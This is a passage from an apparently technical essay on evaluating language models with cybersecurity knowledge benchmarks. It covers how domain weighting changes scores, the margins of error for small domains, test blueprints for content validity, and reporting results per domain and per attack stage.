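| Command-line tools | 16.7% | 92.7% | 93.6% | 88.8% | 90.1% |
| Kali tools | 16.7% | 86.4% | 87.2% | 81.2% | 83.3% |
| **Overall** | | 90.6% | 91.5% | 87.7% | 88.0% |

GPT-5.4's scores on these five parts range from 86.4% to 93.2%, so its overall score would stay within that range whatever the mix. Weighting the parts equally changes its score by only half a point, whereas changing the marking method changed Gemma-4's score by about 40 points on the same questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scores higher than GPT-5.4 on every part, so it would stay ahead however the parts were weighted.

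Gemma-4 and Qwen3.6 are closer, with Qwen3.6 slightly ahead overall. Gemma-4 leads by 1 point on the two knowledge parts, and Qwen3.6 leads by 1.7 points on the two tool parts. Each of these differences has a margin of error of about 1 point, so a team that wants help with tools has a reason to prefer Qwen3.6, while Gemma-4's lead in knowledge is less certain.

The mix has less effect as models approach 100% in every domain. If a model scored between 96% and 99% in every domain, shifting 40% of the questions to other domains would change its score by at most 1.2 points. Faulty questions, which make up an estimated 2–3% of CyberMetric, could affect the score more than that.

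However, a model can score close to 100% in the domains a set covers and far lower in others. In tests by Keppler and colleagues, GPT-5 scored 97.5% on CyberMetric-80 and 53.2% on questions about Fortinet's products. If a set had 10% questions like the Fortinet ones and 90% like CyberMetric's, GPT-5 would score about 93%. Adding one neglected subject could thus lower its score more than changing the proportions of subjects on which it already does well.

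Mixing different kinds of task has an even larger effect. In AthenaBench, GPT-5.4 answered 91.0% of 3,000 knowledge questions correctly but identified the attacker in only 30.0% of 100 threat descriptions. Pooling all 3,100 items gives a score of 89%, while weighting the two tasks equally gives 60.5%. Readers need to know the weights behind such an average, even if every task is about threat intelligence.

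### Small domains and missing ones

Reweighting assumes that the accuracies are reliable, but they may not be in small domains. CyberMetric's 2,000-question version has 37 questions with a cloud label. The usual formula for a 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(*a*(1 − *a*) ÷ *n*),

where *n* is the number of questions. For a model that answers 90% of the 37 correctly, the margin is 9.7 points either way.

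Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, warn against using this formula for sets with fewer than a few hundred questions. In their simulations with 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true accuracy 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. The formula would also give a model that got all 37 cloud questions right a margin of zero, which wrongly implies that its true accuracy is certain to be 100%.

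They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which uses a different formula:

(*a* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*a*(1 − *a*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96.

The Wilson interval for a score of 90% on 37 questions runs from about 76% to 96%, and for a perfect score it runs from about 91% to 100%. Two models with quite different knowledge of the cloud could easily get the same score on so few questions.

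Reweighting makes this uncertainty more important. Suppose a model gets 90% right on both the 37 cloud questions and the other 1,963. Its unweighted score has a margin of error of about 1.3 points. If a cloud team raises the weight of the cloud questions to 30%, the margin grows to about 3 points, because that 30% of the score depends on only 37 questions. The reweighted score is about as precise as a score from 370 questions that already had a 30% share of cloud questions.

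Even these margins are too small if the questions overlap. Bowyer and colleagues give the example of a model that misunderstands a passage of text and so may get every question about it wrong. CSEBenchmark has a similar structure, since GPT-4-Turbo wrote five questions on each topic. Its 219 cloud questions probably cover fewer than 50 topics, so they provide less evidence about cloud knowledge than 219 questions on different topics would.

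Reweighting cannot make up for a domain that has no questions. Suppose reverse engineering is 10% of the target mix, but the question set doesn't cover it, and a model scores 90% on everything else. Its score on the full target could be anywhere from 81% to 91%, depending on how well it would do on reverse engineering. Assigning reverse engineering the average score from the other domains would hide the lack of data.

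The same problem can arise within a domain. If most of a set's cloud questions concerned privacy rules, a security team interested in stolen cloud accounts would need new questions, because reweighting the existing ones would not be enough.

### Planning coverage before writing questions

In test design, *content validity* is the extent to which a test covers all the important parts of what it is meant to measure. It differs from consistency, since a benchmark can produce the same score every time while systematically covering too little of its subject (*EvalSafetyGap*, 2026).

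Many benchmarks have this weakness. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. Of these, 12.3% took their questions only from readily available data, and another 27.0% did so in part. Only 17.1% used any random sampling from a defined range of possible tasks. Berriche and colleagues note that the review did not include cybersecurity benchmarks, but the sets described earlier also relied heavily on convenient documents, exams and contributors.

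Bean and colleagues recommend defining the subject, stating what it excludes and measuring its parts separately. They also recommend random or stratified sampling, which means dividing the subject into parts and sampling from each. A test blueprint does this by fixing the number of questions of each kind before anyone writes them. Here is an invented one for a set on knowledge useful to attackers:

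| Domain | Concepts | Procedures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding weaknesses in code | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| Writing exploits | 40 | 110 | 150 |
| Reverse engineering | 50 | 150 | 200 |
| Attacks on company networks | 50 | 100 | 150 |
| Attacks on cloud accounts | 50 | 100 | 150 |
| **Total** | 250 | 600 | 850 |

Such a table would have shown CSEBenchmark's empty cell for cloud procedures before any questions were generated, while there was still time to look for a suitable manual. Each row could also list subtopics, such as stolen keys and excessive permissions, so that 150 cloud questions don't all test the same mistake.

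The minimum number of questions for a domain depends on how precise its score needs to be. For a margin of error of 5 percentage points, a domain needs about 140 questions if a model gets 90% right, or about 250 if it gets 80% right. For a margin of 3 points, it needs about 385 if the model gets 90% right. These figures come from the usual formula and assume that the questions are independent, so they should be treated as minimums.

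A set that meets such minimums need not be large. If CSEBenchmark had 140 questions in each of its seven subdomains, it would have 980 questions, less than a tenth of its present size. For a model with 90% accuracy, the margin of error on the overall score would be about 2 points. The full set has a smaller margin, but much of that precision comes from thousands of questions on programming and the web. Bean and colleagues also argue that a smaller, well-designed set can be more valid than a larger one, and cheaper to run.

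Suryanto and colleagues used quotas to build RedSage-Bench, which shows that fixed shares are practical even for a very large question set. Sampling from questions a model has already generated is easier than writing to a detailed blueprint, but it works only for topics those questions cover. If there were too few good reverse engineering questions, for example, filling the quota would require more source material or a human expert.

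Blueprints also have drawbacks. Practical questions on difficult topics take longer to write and check, so makers may fill a fixed quota with easy ones. Requiring a certain number of questions on procedures helps, but someone still has to check that the questions test what the blueprint specifies. The blueprint also reflects its makers' opinion of what matters. Publishing it would at least let others see and challenge that opinion, which is much harder when the mix depends on how long the source documents happen to be.

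### Reporting results by domain

Researchers can make existing sets more useful without adding questions by publishing the number of questions and each model's accuracy in every domain. A cloud team could then see that a score of 90% is based on 37 relevant questions, and an auditor could calculate a different average from the same results. Publishing the marked answer to each question would be even better, because others could then sort the questions into their own categories.

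Berriche and colleagues propose that benchmark makers publish a standard record of how they produced each score, including the questions, the prompt and the marking rules. The domain counts would fit easily into that record. The margins belong there too, because they can differ greatly between benchmarks. When Berriche and colleagues resampled questions, the margin was about 0.4 points on RedSage-Bench and up to 7.5 points on the 100-question MMLU Computer Security. Only 16.0% of the 445 benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

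More detailed results also create more chances to be misled. If a researcher compares ten models in ten domains, some model will probably score unusually well in at least one by luck. A lead in a single small domain should count for little unless it also appears on a second set of questions.

Developers could also choose the weights that make their model look best. Depending on the weights, GPT-4o's score on CSEBenchmark could be reported as 85.4%, 89.1% or 91.5%, and each choice has a plausible justification. The remedy is to choose and publish the target mix before testing, and to report the unweighted score beside the reweighted one.

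### Choosing a target for the use

A team choosing a model to buy should base the target mix on the work the model will do. It could list its recurring tasks, estimate each one's share of the work and match the tasks to domains, much as ISC2 studies jobs before setting its exam weights. Frequency shouldn't be the only factor, because a company may seldom investigate a serious intrusion, but a wrong answer during one could be very expensive.

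An average also lets a high score in one domain make up for a low score in another. That is reasonable when several people can share the work, but not when one task is essential. For example, a team that needs a model to investigate intrusions could require at least 85% on forensics and use the weighted average only to choose among models that meet that standard.

To judge how much a model could help an attacker, evaluators should exclude compliance from the target and report results separately for each stage of an attack. Suppose a model scores 95% on three stages and 40% on writing exploits. Its average is 81%, but an attacker who relied on it for everything might never get a working exploit. Someone who already had one could still benefit from the model's knowledge of the other three stages. A safety team therefore has to compare the model's results at each stage with what different attackers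 already know.
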